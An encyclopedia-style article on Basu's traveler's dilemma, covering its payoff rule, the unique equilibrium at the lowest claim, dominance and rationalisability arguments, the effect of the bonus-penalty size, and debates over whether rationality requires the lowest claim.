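# The traveler's dilemma: its bonus and penalty, its equilibrium, and what a punishing option does to it

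## The game, its payoffs and the terms used to analyse it

The traveler's dilemma is a two-player game studied in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each player names a number without knowing the other's. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it also gets a bonus, and the other pays a penalty of the same size. Under standard game theory, each player should name the lowest number the rules allow. When the bonus is small, most people name a high number instead and earn much more by doing so. The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the game in *The Traveler's Dilemma* (1994), published in the *American Economic Review*.

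### The airline's offer

In *The Traveler's Dilemma*, a 2007 Scientific American article for general readers, Basu names the travelers Lucy and Pete. They are flying home from a remote Pacific island with identical antiques, which the airline damages. The airline manager is willing to pay but doesn't know what the antiques cost, and he expects both travelers to inflate the price if he simply asks. So he has each of them write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, without conferring. If the numbers match, he takes that number as the price and pays it to both. If they differ, he takes the lower number as the price and assumes that whoever wrote the higher one is cheating. He then pays the lower number plus $2 to the traveler who wrote it, as a reward for honesty, and the lower number minus $2 to the other, as a punishment.

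In the version retold in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025), matching reports give the manager some reason to think that both travelers are honest, and differing reports give him some reason to trust the lower one. But nobody checks the real price, and once the manager has made his offer, Lucy's payment depends only on the two numbers the travelers write down.

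Basu says he wanted the game to contest the narrow view of rational behaviour he found among economists and many political scientists, to challenge the libertarian presumption that selfish choices make an economy run efficiently, and to bring out a logical paradox in the idea of rationality. He wrote of the paradox in 1994, "All intuition seems to militate against all formal reasoning," as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Traveler’s Dilemma* (2013). He wanted to explain why players would refuse to claim 2 even if their rationality were common knowledge, meaning that each is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. By 2007 he blamed the assumption of common knowledge itself, in *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*, a sidebar to his Scientific American article. He compares the assumption to the set of all sets, which mathematicians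 took for granted until they traced several paradoxes to it.

### The payoff rule

Call the number a player writes a claim, the lowest claim the rules allow the floor, and the highest the ceiling. Call the sum that the manager adds for the lower claimant and takes from the higher one *p*. (Other authors write R, r, b or T.) Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*, state the rule for any floor and ceiling. A player who claims *a* against an opponent who claims *b* receives

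- *a*, if *a* = *b*;
- *a* + *p*, if *a* is lower than *b*;
- *b* − *p*, if *a* is higher than *b*.

In these examples, *p* = 2, as in the story, and Lucy's claim is written first. At (100, 100), each traveler gets $100. At (99, 100), Lucy gets 99 + 2 = $101 and Pete gets 99 − 2 = $97, so lowering her claim by one dollar gains Lucy $1 and costs Pete $3. At (46, 100), Lucy gets $48 and Pete gets $44. Pete would get the same $44 for any claim from 47 up, because the higher claimant's payoff depends only on the lower claim.

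The bonus and the penalty cancel, so the airline always pays twice the lower claim: $200 in the first case, $198 in the second and $92 in the third. The travelers' joint earnings are therefore highest when both claim 100, and they fall whenever one traveler undercuts a tie (claims one unit less than the other). This counts against the libertarian presumption, because each traveler makes the pair poorer by seeking a private gain.

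### Reading the payoff table

Each traveler has 99 possible claims, so the full payoff table has 9,801 cells, but its corners are enough to show the pattern. The cells give Lucy's payoffs in dollars, with *p* = 2. Because the rule treats both travelers alike, Pete's payoff for any pair of claims is what Lucy would get if the two claims were swapped.

| Lucy's claim ↓ / Pete's claim → | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | 98 | 99 | 100 |
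|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | … | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | … | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | … | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 98 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 96 | 99 | 101 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 96 | 97 | 100 |

A **best response** is an action that pays a player most, given what the other player does. Lucy's best response to 100 is 99, because the largest payoff for her in the last column is 101, in the row for 99. Her best response to 99 is 98, which pays her $100, and her best response to 3 is 2. In general, she does best to undercut Pete by one. Goeree and Holt note in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* that this requires *p* to be greater than 1, because Lucy gives up one unit of the lower claim to collect *p*. If Pete claims 2, Lucy cannot go lower, so her best response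 is to match him.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. The pair (100, 100) is not an equilibrium, because either traveler could move to 99 and earn $101. The pair (99, 100) is not one either. Lucy cannot do better, but Pete could raise his payoff from $97 to $100 by moving from 100 to 98. The game's only equilibrium is (2, 2). It is strict because a player who changes alone loses money, dropping from $2 to nothing.

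One strategy strictly **dominates** another if it pays the player more whatever the opponent does. It weakly dominates the other if it never pays less and sometimes pays more. The bottom two rows of the table show that Lucy earns the same with 99 as with 100 against any claim from 2 to 98. Against 99 she earns $99 rather than $97, and against 100 she earns $101 rather than $100. So 99 weakly dominates 100, as Moro, Auday and Tohmé (2018) point out in *On Rationality in the Traveler’s Dilemma*. No other claim is dominated, because every claim below 100 is the single best response to the claim one above it (99 to 100, 98 to 99, and so on).

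*Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma* (Becker, Carter and Naeve, 2005) describes a claim of 100 as strictly dominated. This appears to contradict the analysis above, but it is also correct, though only if **mixed strategies** are allowed, as they are in that paper. In a mixed strategy, a player fixes a probability for each claim and lets chance pick, while a pure strategy is a single claim made for certain. Suppose that Lucy gives 99 a probability of about two thirds and makes each lower claim, down to 2, a third as likely as the one just above it. Against 100 she earns about $100.50 on average, while claiming 100 would earn her $100. Against 2 she earns a minute fraction of a cent on average, since she almost never picks 2, but claiming 100 would earn her nothing. She also earns more on average than she would by claiming 100 against every claim in between.

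Such a mixture must exist because of a general result that David Pearce proved in 1984 and Apt (2011) gives in *A Primer on Strategic Games*. In a finite two-player game, some mixed strategy strictly dominates a pure strategy exactly when the pure strategy is not a best response to any belief about the opponent. Claiming 100 is never a best response. If Lucy thinks Pete might claim 100, she does better by claiming 99. If she is sure he will claim less than 100, she does better by making the highest claim she thinks he might make.

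### With only two claims, a prisoner's dilemma

If Lucy and Pete can claim only 2 or 3, the game reduces to the four cells at the top left of the table. If Pete claims 3, Lucy gets $4 by claiming 2 and $3 by claiming 3. If Pete claims 2, she gets $2 by claiming 2 and nothing by claiming 3. Claiming 2 therefore strictly dominates claiming 3 for both players. Each gets $2, although each would have got $3 if both had claimed 3.

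The two-claim game is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the field. Police question two suspects separately, and each can betray the other by incriminating them or keep silent. A suspect does best by betraying a partner who keeps silent. The second-best result is that both keep silent, the third is that both betray, and the worst is to keep silent and be betrayed. Apt gives these four results payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the two-claim game, claiming 2 corresponds to betrayal, and the payoffs in the same order are 4, 3, 2 and 0.

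Basu remarks in Scientific American that neither of these small games contains a real dilemma, and he has a point. In each, one choice is best for Lucy whatever Pete does, so she need not consider what he will do or what he thinks of her. In the full game, no claim is always best. Claiming 2 is best if Pete claims 2 or 3, but a higher claim is better if he claims anything from 4 to 100. If he claims 100, for example, she earns $4 by claiming 2 but $101 by claiming 99. Whether 2 is a sensible claim therefore depends on what she expects Pete to claim, which should depend in turn on what he expects of her.

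How closely the full game resembles a prisoner's dilemma depends on which claims one compares. Ramírez and colleagues treat each pair of claims as a small game. If the two claims are less than *p* apart, the small game is a prisoner's dilemma. With *p* = 2, this is true only of neighbours such as 2 and 3, or 99 and 100. If the claims are more than *p* apart, the result is a coordination game, in which each player does best to match the other. (At a distance of exactly *p*, undercutting breaks even.) If the two claims are 2 and 100, for example, Lucy should claim 2 if Pete does. If he claims 100, she should also claim 100, which gets her $100 rather than $4. Both ties are equilibria of this small game, and the high one is better for both players. Claiming 100 is also the less risky choice, because if Lucy thinks Pete is equally likely to make either claim, she can expect $50 from claiming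 100 and $3 from claiming 2.

A larger *p* turns more of these pairs into prisoner's dilemmas. Once *p* exceeds the distance from floor to ceiling, none of the pairs is a coordination game. Even then, no claim in the full game is best against every opposing claim, since the best response to the ceiling is still the claim just below it.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) treats the traveler's dilemma as a prisoner's dilemma with many strategies instead of two. It also notes a resemblance to price competition that Basu had pointed out in 1994. In Bertrand competition, two firms sell the same product, and the firm with the lower price gets all the customers. Each firm wants to price just below the other, but both would earn more if neither tried. Unlike the firm with the higher price, which sells nothing, the traveler with the higher claim still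 collects the lower claim minus *p*. At *p* = 2, this can be nearly all of the lower claim.

### Ranges in later work

Later researchers have kept Basu's rule but changed the floor, the ceiling and *p*, so a claim means little until one knows the range it came from. Three ranges recur:

- **2 to 100**, with *p* = 2. This is Basu's original game, in dollars. Becker and colleagues put it to members of the Game Theory Society.
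- **80 to 200**, with *p* anywhere from 5 to 80. Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt used this range, in cents, in a 1999 laboratory experiment at the University of Virginia.
- **180 to 300**. Goeree and Holt used it in cents, once with *p* = 5 and once with *p* = 180. The economist Ariel Rubinstein used it in imaginary dollars, with *p* = 5, in a web survey of people who were about to attend his lectures.

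A claim of 180 is thus close to the ceiling in the 1999 experiment and is the floor in the other two studies.

*Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) sets the floor at 1, which moves the equilibrium to (1, 1). Capra and colleagues let players claim from 4 to 8 in steps of one half, with *p* = 1. Undercutting is still worthwhile because *p* only has to exceed the step. A player who undercuts by half a unit gives up 0.5 and collects 1.

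The floor also helps determine a player's lowest possible payoff, which is the floor minus *p* and comes from making the higher claim against an opponent who claims the floor. In Basu's original game this payoff is zero. Moro and colleagues observe that with a *p* of 80 and the floor still at 2, a player could end up $78 in debt. In both Virginia experiments the largest *p* equals the floor, so no claim can make a player lose money.

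## Why the lowest claim is the only equilibrium

If both travelers claim 2, neither gains by changing alone, so (2, 2) is an equilibrium. Showing that it is the only one means ruling out the other 9,800 pairs of claims, and then every pair of mixed strategies. The proofs below work for any floor and ceiling if *p* is greater than 1.

### Single claims

If two claims differ, such as 46 and 100, the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus *p*. That player would gain *p* by matching the lower claim, so the pair is not an equilibrium. If both players claim the same number *c* above the floor, each receives *c*, but a player who undercuts by 1 receives *c* − 1 + *p*. The gain is *p* − 1, so with *p* above 1 this tie is not an equilibrium either. The only equilibrium is the tie at the floor, where nobody can claim less and a player who claims more loses *p*.

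Basu gives a longer argument in Scientific American. Lucy thinks of claiming 100, sees that 99 would pay her more, realises that Pete will see this too, moves to 98, and so on down to 2. Ramírez and colleagues call this descent the "stairway to hell". Uniqueness can be proved without it, because at any tie above 2 either traveler would gain by claiming one dollar less. At (57, 57), for example, either would gain a dollar by claiming 56, whatever anyone thinks about 58 or 100. The full descent matters for a stronger conclusion, that players who reason well will actually choose 2.

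### Mixed strategies

Mixed strategies need their own argument because a game can have an equilibrium in mixed strategies even when it has none in single choices. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side, so no pair of single choices is an equilibrium. But if both pick a side at random, each half of the time, neither can do better by changing strategy. An argument about single claims therefore doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which both travelers spread their claims over the nineties, so that neither knows which number to undercut.

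In any mixed equilibrium, as Apt sets out, every claim that a player makes with positive probability must earn that player the same average payoff, and no other claim can earn more. Otherwise the player would gain by moving probability to the better claim.

Now suppose that the travelers are in some equilibrium, and let *h* be the highest claim that either of them ever makes. Suppose that *h* is above the floor and that Lucy is the one who sometimes makes it. If Pete sometimes claims *h* too, compare what she gets from *h* with what she would get from *h* − 1:

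| Pete's claim | Lucy gets with *h* | Lucy gets with *h* − 1 | Her gain from *h* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any *b* below *h* − 1 | *b* − *p* | *b* − *p* | 0 |
| *h* − 1 | *h* − 1 − *p* | *h* − 1 | *p* |
| *h* | *h* | *h* − 1 + *p* | *p* − 1 |

She never loses by the change, and she gains whenever Pete claims *h*, which he sometimes does. So *h* − 1 earns her more on average than *h*, and she should never claim *h*.

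If Pete never claims *h*, Lucy's claim of *h* is always the higher one. Let *m* be the highest claim Pete does make. If Lucy claims *m* instead of *h*, she gains *p* when Pete claims *m* and gets the same as before when he claims less, so again she should never claim *h*. Both cases contradict the assumption that she sometimes claims *h* in equilibrium. Therefore *h* cannot be above the floor of 2, and both travelers always claim 2.

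Suppose each traveler tosses a coin to decide between 90 and 100, with *p* = 2. Lucy's claim of 100 earns her $100 half the time and $88 the other half, or $94 on average. A claim of 99 would earn her $101 or $88, an average of $94.50. She can tell that 99 is better without knowing how Pete's coin will land, because 100 is the highest number he might write.

The proof is shorter if we consider only symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy. Then both sometimes claim *h*, and the table is enough to complete the proof. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on how signals of similarity can lead players to cooperate, uses this version. The shorter proof doesn't rule out equilibria in which the players use different strategies, so the full proof also needs the case where Pete never claims *h*.

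Many games have several equilibria, and theorists have devised extra conditions, called refinements, to discard the implausible ones. In *Iterated Regret Minimization*, Halpern and Pass (2013) point out that two well-known refinements, perfect equilibrium and sequential equilibrium, make no difference in the traveler's dilemma. Refinements can only choose among the equilibria a game already has, and this game has only one.

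### What the bonus and penalty do

The size of *p* matters at only one step of the proof. Matching a lower claim raises a traveler's payoff for any positive *p*, but undercutting a tie raises it only if *p* is greater than 1, so the game is very different below that value.

At *p* = 0 both travelers receive the lower claim. Claiming 100 is then weakly dominant, because it earns Lucy whatever amount Pete claims, and a lower claim could only reduce that. Every tie is still an equilibrium. If both claim 2, for instance, Lucy gains nothing by raising her claim alone, because Pete's 2 still sets the payment. She loses nothing either, so this equilibrium isn't strict. The only strict equilibrium is (100, 100).

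With *p* at 50 cents, all 99 ties become strict equilibria. A traveler who undercuts a tie gives up a dollar to collect 50 cents, and one who raises their claim above it pays a 50-cent penalty. Both travelers prefer the tie at 100 to any other.

At *p* = 1, undercutting by one breaks even, and undercutting by more loses money. Every tie is still an equilibrium, but (2, 2) is now the only strict one. If *p* rises by another cent, no tie above 2 is an equilibrium, and the best equilibrium for the travelers drops from $100 each to $2 each.

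In the two-claim games that Ramírez and colleagues study, neighbouring claims change from a coordination game to a prisoner's dilemma as *p* passes 1. Claims further apart may still form coordination games, but no high tie is an equilibrium, because a player would earn more by switching to the claim just below it.

Whether a bonus is small therefore depends on the step between claims. Suppose two people may each name any amount from £0 to £1,000,000 in whole pence. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher one pays the other two pence. The step is one penny and *p* is two pence, so the only equilibrium is for both to name £0. If the payment were one penny, both naming £1,000,000 would also be an equilibrium.

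Once *p* is above 1, raising it further does not change the equilibrium. Halpern and Pass count this against the standard solution concepts, which give the same answer whether a traveler risks $2 or $50 by claiming too much. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) contains a measure that does rise with *p*. Suppose each player received, on top of the usual payoff, a fixed multiple of what the two earn together. A traveler who undercuts (100, 100) by $1 gains *p* − 1 but lowers the joint earnings from $200 to $198, so the multiple must be at least (*p* − 1)/2 to cancel the gain. (Deeper cuts gain less and reduce the joint earnings more, so they require no larger multiple.) This smallest multiple is the game's selfishness level. It is one half at *p* = 2 and 39.5 at *p* = 80, and it shrinks towards zero as *p* falls towards 1. Keeping the travelers at 100 therefore takes a much larger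 concern for joint earnings when *p* is large.

### Removing weakly dominated claims

The uniqueness proofs show that no other pair of strategies is stable, but not how two people who have never met would arrive at 2. Game theorists usually explain this by repeatedly removing the claims that a rational player would not make. Whether real players could be expected to reason this way depends on what they know about each other's rationality.

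Halpern and Pass begin with weak dominance. Claiming 99 weakly dominates claiming 100, so they remove 100 for both travelers. In the full game, 98 doesn't dominate 99, because against a claim of 100, 99 earns $101 and 98 earns only $100. Once 100 is gone, 98 weakly dominates 99. After they remove 99, 97 weakly dominates 98. Each round removes exactly one claim from each traveler, and after 98 rounds only 2 is left.

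Removing weakly dominated strategies can eliminate equilibria, as Apt shows with examples. The traveler's dilemma is another example at *p* = 1, where 99 still weakly dominates 100: the two claims earn the same against 100, and 99 earns a dollar more against 99. The rounds proceed as before and end at 2, although all 99 pairs of equal claims are equilibria. If the procedure leaves each player one strategy, those strategies form an equilibrium, but this does not prove that the equilibrium is unique.

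Halpern and Pass also quote a puzzle about this reasoning from a textbook by the economists Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green. A player rejects a weakly dominated strategy because every choice by the opponent is possible, but in later rounds the player assumes that the opponent will not make some of those choices. Lucy preferred 99 to 100 because Pete might claim 99 or 100. Two rounds later she has ruled out both, and 99 and 100 pay her the same against every claim that remains, so she no longer has her original reason for removing 100. Halpern and Pass describe a repair by Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, in which players treat the removed strategies as infinitely unlikely rather than impossible. Lucy then keeps an infinitely small reason to prefer 99.

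### Rationalisable claims

Rationalisability avoids this puzzle. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce developed the idea in separate papers in 1984. It removes an action only if no belief about the opponent would make that action a best response. It then allows only beliefs about the opponent's remaining actions and repeats the test. The actions that survive every round are rationalisable.

Suppose the highest claim Lucy thinks Pete might make is *K*, which is above 2. By the earlier comparison between *h* and *h* − 1, claiming *K* − 1 is never worse for her than claiming *K*, and it is better if Pete claims *K*. A claim above *K* is worse still, since it would certainly make her the higher claimant. Her best response is therefore at most *K* − 1. Since *K* cannot exceed 100, no belief justifies claiming 100. When neither traveler expects 100, no belief justifies 99, and the same reasoning rules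 out each lower claim in turn, leaving only 2.

The argument also works upwards. Lucy may defend a claim of 97 by saying that she expects Pete to claim 98, but she must then explain why a rational Pete would do so. Perhaps he expects her to claim 99, because he thinks that she expects him to claim 100. But her explanation fails there, because nothing she could do would make 100 his best response. Every claim above 2 depends on a belief that the other traveler might claim something higher, and each such chain of beliefs ends at 100, which no belief can justify. A claim of 2 avoids this problem because it is the best response to the other traveler also claiming 2.

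Unlike repeated weak dominance, this procedure never removes an equilibrium. Apt cites Bernheim's result that a finite game has the same equilibria, including mixed ones, before and after the removals. Since only one claim is left for each traveler, this is another proof that (2, 2) is the only equilibrium. At *p* = 1, rationalisability removes nothing because every claim is a best response to itself.

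The two procedures and the equilibria compare as follows for the original range of 2 to 100:

| *p* | Equilibria in single claims | Left by repeated weak dominance | Rationalisable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | every tie | 100 | all |
| between 0 and 1 | every tie | all | all |
| 1 | every tie | 2 | all |
| above 1 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

### Strict dominance and the role of mixtures

A player can reject a strictly dominated strategy without assuming that the opponent might make any possible choice. At *p* = 2, strict dominance eliminates a claim of 100 only if mixed strategies are allowed as alternatives, and published accounts disagree about the result.

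A small version of the game shows the difference. Let the travelers claim only 2, 3 or 4, with *p* = 2. The cells give Lucy's payoffs in dollars:

| Lucy's strategy ↓ / Pete's claim → | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 or 3, with equal probability | 1 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

An even mixture of 2 and 3 strictly dominates 4, although neither claim does so alone. Against 4, claims of 2 and 4 both earn $4, and against 2, claims of 3 and 4 both earn nothing. The mixture earns more than 4 against every claim because 2 and 3 each beat 4 where the other only ties it. After 4 is removed, only 2 and 3 remain, and 2 strictly dominates 3.

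Halpern and Pass state that no strategy in the traveler's dilemma is "strongly dominated", their term for strictly dominated, and that every strategy therefore survives. At *p* = 2 this is true if the dominating strategy must be a single claim. In the full game, claims from 3 to 100 all earn nothing against 2, so none of the claims from 3 to 99 strictly dominates 100. A claim of 2 doesn't either, because it does better than 100 against 2 but earns $4 instead of $100 against 100. Nothing dominates any lower claim.

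However, Halpern and Pass extend their statement to mixed strategies, where it is false. The extension also conflicts with their own correct remark that only (2, 2) is rationalisable. By Pearce's theorem, removing claims by strict dominance, with mixtures allowed, leaves exactly the rationalisable claims.

In *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, Stefanos Leonardos and Costis Melolidakis correctly conclude that repeated strict dominance solves the game, but the mixture they use to remove 100 doesn't strictly dominate it. It consists of 99 almost all of the time and 2 with a probability below 1/97, a limit that ensures the mixture earns more than $100 against a claim of 100. But if Pete claims 50, Lucy gets $48 from either 99 or 100 and only $4 from 2, so adding a little of 2 makes her worse off than claiming 100. The mixture fails to beat 100 against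 any claim from 6 to 98.

To do better than 100 when Pete claims 50, a mixture needs some weight on claims near 50. Lucy would earn $50 by claiming 50, $51 by claiming 49, and $50 by claiming 48. The same holds around every other number Pete might write. The earlier mixture, which makes each claim from 98 down to 2 a third as likely as the one above it, has enough weight near each of these numbers. The result therefore holds despite the error in their example.

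Apt describes a similar procedure for the beauty contest, a game in which three or more players choose whole numbers from 1 to 100 and those closest to two thirds of the average share a prize. In each of 99 rounds, the highest remaining number is removed because a mixed strategy strictly dominates it, which leaves only 1. As in the traveler's dilemma, the equilibrium is the lowest choice, and players can reach it only by thinking through many rounds.

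### When the floor dominates by itself

If *p* is large enough, the mixtures are unnecessary, because the floor alone strictly dominates the highest remaining claim, *h*. If the opponent claims the floor, claiming the floor earns *p* more than claiming *h*. If the opponent claims more, claiming the floor earns the floor plus *p*. Claiming *h* then earns the opponent's claim minus *p* if that claim is below *h*, and *h* if the opponent also claims *h*. The floor's advantage is smallest in this last case, so it strictly dominates *h* exactly when *p* exceeds the difference between *h* and the floor.

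In the original range, the lowest and highest claims differ by 98. If *p* is greater than 98, claiming 2 strictly dominates claiming 100. The difference shrinks with each removal, so 2 then strictly dominates 99, 98 and each later highest claim in turn. Halpern and Pass's statement is therefore wrong for *p* above 98, even when only domination by a single claim is considered. With *p* = 50, removing the claims from 100 down to 52 requires mixtures, but 2 alone strictly dominates each highest claim from 51 down. With *p* = 2, claiming 2 strictly dominates only 3, in the last round.

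The laboratory games also differ in this respect. Goeree and Holt used claims from 180 to 300, a distance of 120. In their treatment with *p* = 180, claiming 180 pays strictly more than claiming 300 whatever the other player claims, so a player can see that 300 is a mistake by comparing just two claims. This isn't true of their treatment with *p* = 5, or of any treatment that Capra and colleagues ran, because their largest *p* was 80 and the distance was also 120.

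However large *p* is, a claim of 2 strictly dominates only the highest remaining claim in each round, so eliminating the claims from 100 down to 3 still takes 98 rounds.

### How bad an equilibrium can be

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is at least as good for both players and better for one of them. With *p* = 2, only three of the 9,801 pairs of claims are Pareto efficient: (100, 100), which pays $100 each, and the two pairs of 99 and 100, which pay $101 to the traveler who claims 99 and $97 to the other. The equilibrium pays each traveler only $2. Each earns more than that if both claim 5 or more, as they do in about 94 percent of the pairs, so two people choosing at random would usually do better than two people in equilibrium.

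The gap grows without limit as the ceiling rises, because the equilibrium stays at the floor. But an equilibrium can be just as bad in a game without a long range of claims. In one such game, there are four amounts of money, *n*₀ < *n*₁ < *n*₂ < *n*₃, and each player names either *n*₁ or *n*₂. If they name the same amount, both receive it. If they differ, the player who named *n*₁ receives *n*₃ and the other receives *n*₀. Naming *n*₁ pays more whatever the other player does, since *n*₃ is more than *n*₂ and *n*₁ is more than *n*₀, so the only equilibrium is for both to name *n*₁.

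This argument does not depend on how far apart the amounts are. Suppose they are $0, $0.01, $1,000,000 and $1,000,000.01. In equilibrium each player receives one cent, although both could have had a million dollars. A player does worse only by being the only one to name the million, and then receives nothing, which is one cent less. The equilibrium gives the pair the smallest combined payoff of the four possible outcomes.

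The two-option game is a prisoner's dilemma with extreme payoffs. A player who names the low amount gains one cent and costs the other a million dollars. In the traveler's dilemma, Lucy's first undercut from 100 gains her a dollar and costs Pete only three, and bringing both of them down to 2 takes a long series of steps instead of one. Since the low amount strictly dominates the high one in the two-option game, a player who cares only about money should name it even with no idea what the other will do.

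## Does rationality require the lowest claim?

Since no claim is best against every opposing claim, the case for claiming 2 has to be an argument about beliefs. With the three assumptions that Moro and colleagues list as standard, it runs as follows:

1. Each player cares only about how much money he or she receives.
2. Each player makes a claim that is a best response to his or her beliefs about the other's claim.
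3. The payoff rule and the truth of 1 and 2 are common knowledge.
4. So neither player gives any probability to a claim above 2, and both claim 2.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, because removing strictly dominated claims from 100 downwards leaves only 2. The general result is called the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory, the field that studies what players believe about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) states that if players are rational and commonly believe that they are, their choices survive the repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise.

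The argument needs less than common knowledge. If Lucy is rational, she won't claim 100. To rule out 99, she must also be sure that Pete is rational, and to rule out 98, she must be sure that he is sure that she is rational. Each lower claim she rules out takes another layer of certainty, and she needs 97 layers to get down to 2.

### Altruism and mistakes

Basu suggests in Scientific American that many people write 100, even though they understand that 99 would pay them more, because they don't want to let down a fellow traveler for one extra dollar. Some people surely do this, but dollars don't measure everything they want, so they are playing a different game, and the argument for claiming 2 doesn't apply to them. Concern for the other traveler also doesn't explain a claim like 97 well, since it leaves a partner who wrote 100 with $95.

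Other players reason badly, but this can't fully explain the high claims either, because professional game theorists, playing one another for real money, mostly made high claims too. Basu thinks that altruism, socialisation and faulty reasoning probably guide most people's choices, but he doubts that many players would choose 2 without these influences. He has only intuition to support this, and an experimenter can't remove a player's altruism to check. Still, his puzzle is about these imagined players, who are clever and ruthless and want as much money as possible.

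### Refusing to undercut

Basu says he would forget game-theoretic logic, write a large number, perhaps 95, and expect his opponent to write something similar. Both would ignore the argument that the next number down pays more. He sees a kind of "meta-rationality" in this, since both players will do well if they both do it, but he concedes that the idea is hard to formalise.

As it stands, the idea gives Lucy no reason to refuse to undercut. She and Pete both gain if both refuse, but his claim stays the same whatever she writes. If she is sure that he will write 95, she earns $96 by writing 94 and $95 by matching him. A parallel argument for staying silent in the prisoner's dilemma fails for the same reason.

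The argument for claiming 2 tacitly assumes that Lucy doesn't think Pete's claim depends on hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the fundamental theorem needs this assumption. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can be rational for a player who believes that the other will see through her and match her choice. In the traveler's dilemma, even a weak belief of this kind is enough to justify a high claim. Suppose Lucy thinks that Pete will match her claim, whatever it is, with probability *m* and will otherwise claim 2. Claiming 2 then earns her $2 for certain. Claiming 100 earns her $100 with probability *m* and nothing otherwise, so it is better on average if *m* exceeds 2 percent.

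But the travelers write without conferring, so her number cannot influence his. At most, her inclination to write 100 is evidence that someone who thinks as she does will be inclined to write it too. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should act on such evidence when her choice cannot affect his. Those who think she should not will tell her to undercut him, and the traveler's dilemma has no special feature that settles the disagreement.

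### Is common knowledge the culprit?

In 1994 Basu saw "something very rational about rejecting (2, 2)" (quoted in Futility Closet), even for players who satisfied all three premises. By 2007 he had turned against the third premise, common knowledge. In his Scientific American sidebar, he writes that intuition is right about this game but that a better logic is needed to validate it. His comparison of common knowledge to the set of all sets suggests a strong version of this view, that the assumption is incoherent and not just unrealistic.

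The best support for the strong version comes from games in which players take turns. Around 1990 Basu, Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny each argued that common knowledge of rationality breaks down in such games. In a short centipede game, Ann moves, then Bob, then Ann again, and whoever is moving may stop the game or let it continue. Given the payoffs, Ann would stop at her last turn. Bob, expecting this, would stop at his, and Ann, expecting that, should stop at once. If she lets the game continue instead, Bob has seen a move that she would not make if rationality were common knowledge, so he can't go on believing that it is. But Ann's reason to stop at once depended on what Bob would do at this point.

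Robert Aumann and others have defended the standard conclusion. In one version of this defence, Bob only needs to believe that everyone will be rational from now on, and he can believe this whatever Ann did before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this acceptable after a single surprise and less intuitive when surprises are frequent.

Whoever is right about the centipede game, the breakdown cannot occur in the traveler's dilemma, because the travelers write their numbers at the same time and neither sees a surprising move. Common knowledge of rationality is also consistent in their game. Suppose both claim 2, each is certain that the other will, each is certain of the other's certainty, and so on. Both are then making best responses, and no contradiction arises. Basu's comparison with the set of all sets is therefore too strong, since that set does lead to contradictions.

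In 2006, Adam Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler found a paradox in beliefs about beliefs, related to those in set theory. They proved that no model can include every belief that players could define about each other's beliefs, which is a separate issue from common knowledge of rationality.

A weaker diagnosis is still possible. Common knowledge of rationality may not hold among real people, who rarely have three layers of certainty about a stranger, let alone 97.

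### "A large number"

Basu's other response, from his 1994 paper, is that players may think in loosely bounded sets. Lucy doesn't compare 97 with 96. She asks herself whether to write a large number or a small one. Moro and colleagues set out the game as she would then see it:

| Lucy's choice ↓ / Pete's choice → | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | both get a high payoff | both get a low payoff |
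| Low | both get a low payoff | both get a low payoff |

Going high is never worse for Lucy and is better if Pete goes high. The step-by-step removal can't begin because the table has no next lower number.

Basu tested what happens when the set is precise. Suppose Lucy expects Pete to write a number from 90 to 99. She should not write 99, since 98 pays at least as much against every number in that range. Pete reasons the same way and also rules out 99. Both then rule out 98, and so on until only 90 is left. But the best response to 90 is 89, which is outside the set. The same thing happens with any precise set whose highest member is above 2. Basu concludes that nobody can precisely define the large numbers that ruthless people might logically choose.

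He takes this to show that the philosophy is hard, but it also casts doubt on his proposal. Vagueness affects only the lower edge of the set, where it may be unclear whether a claim such as 85 is large. The removal of dominated claims starts at the top, with 100, which is large if any claim is and is dominated by 99.

Lucy escapes the argument because she doesn't think about single numbers, but the manager's form requires her to write one. When she is about to write 97, she can ask whether 96 would be better. If she never asks, she isn't choosing a best response. If she asks but trusts that Pete won't, she believes he is less rational than she is. Either case violates one of the premises, so Basu has not shown how players who satisfy all of them could reject 2.

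Moro and colleagues add that both players would have to see the game in these vague terms, and that this would have to be common knowledge. They also show that the table is wrong when *p* is large. If claims range from 2 to 100 and *p* = 80, claims of 90 and 95 are both high, but the player who claims 90 gets $170 and the player who claims 95 gets $10.

### Facing a stranger

The argument in premises supports only the conclusion that 2 is the rational claim given common knowledge of rationality. It does not support the conclusion that a rational person facing an unknown opponent should claim 2, which is usually bad advice when *p* = 2.

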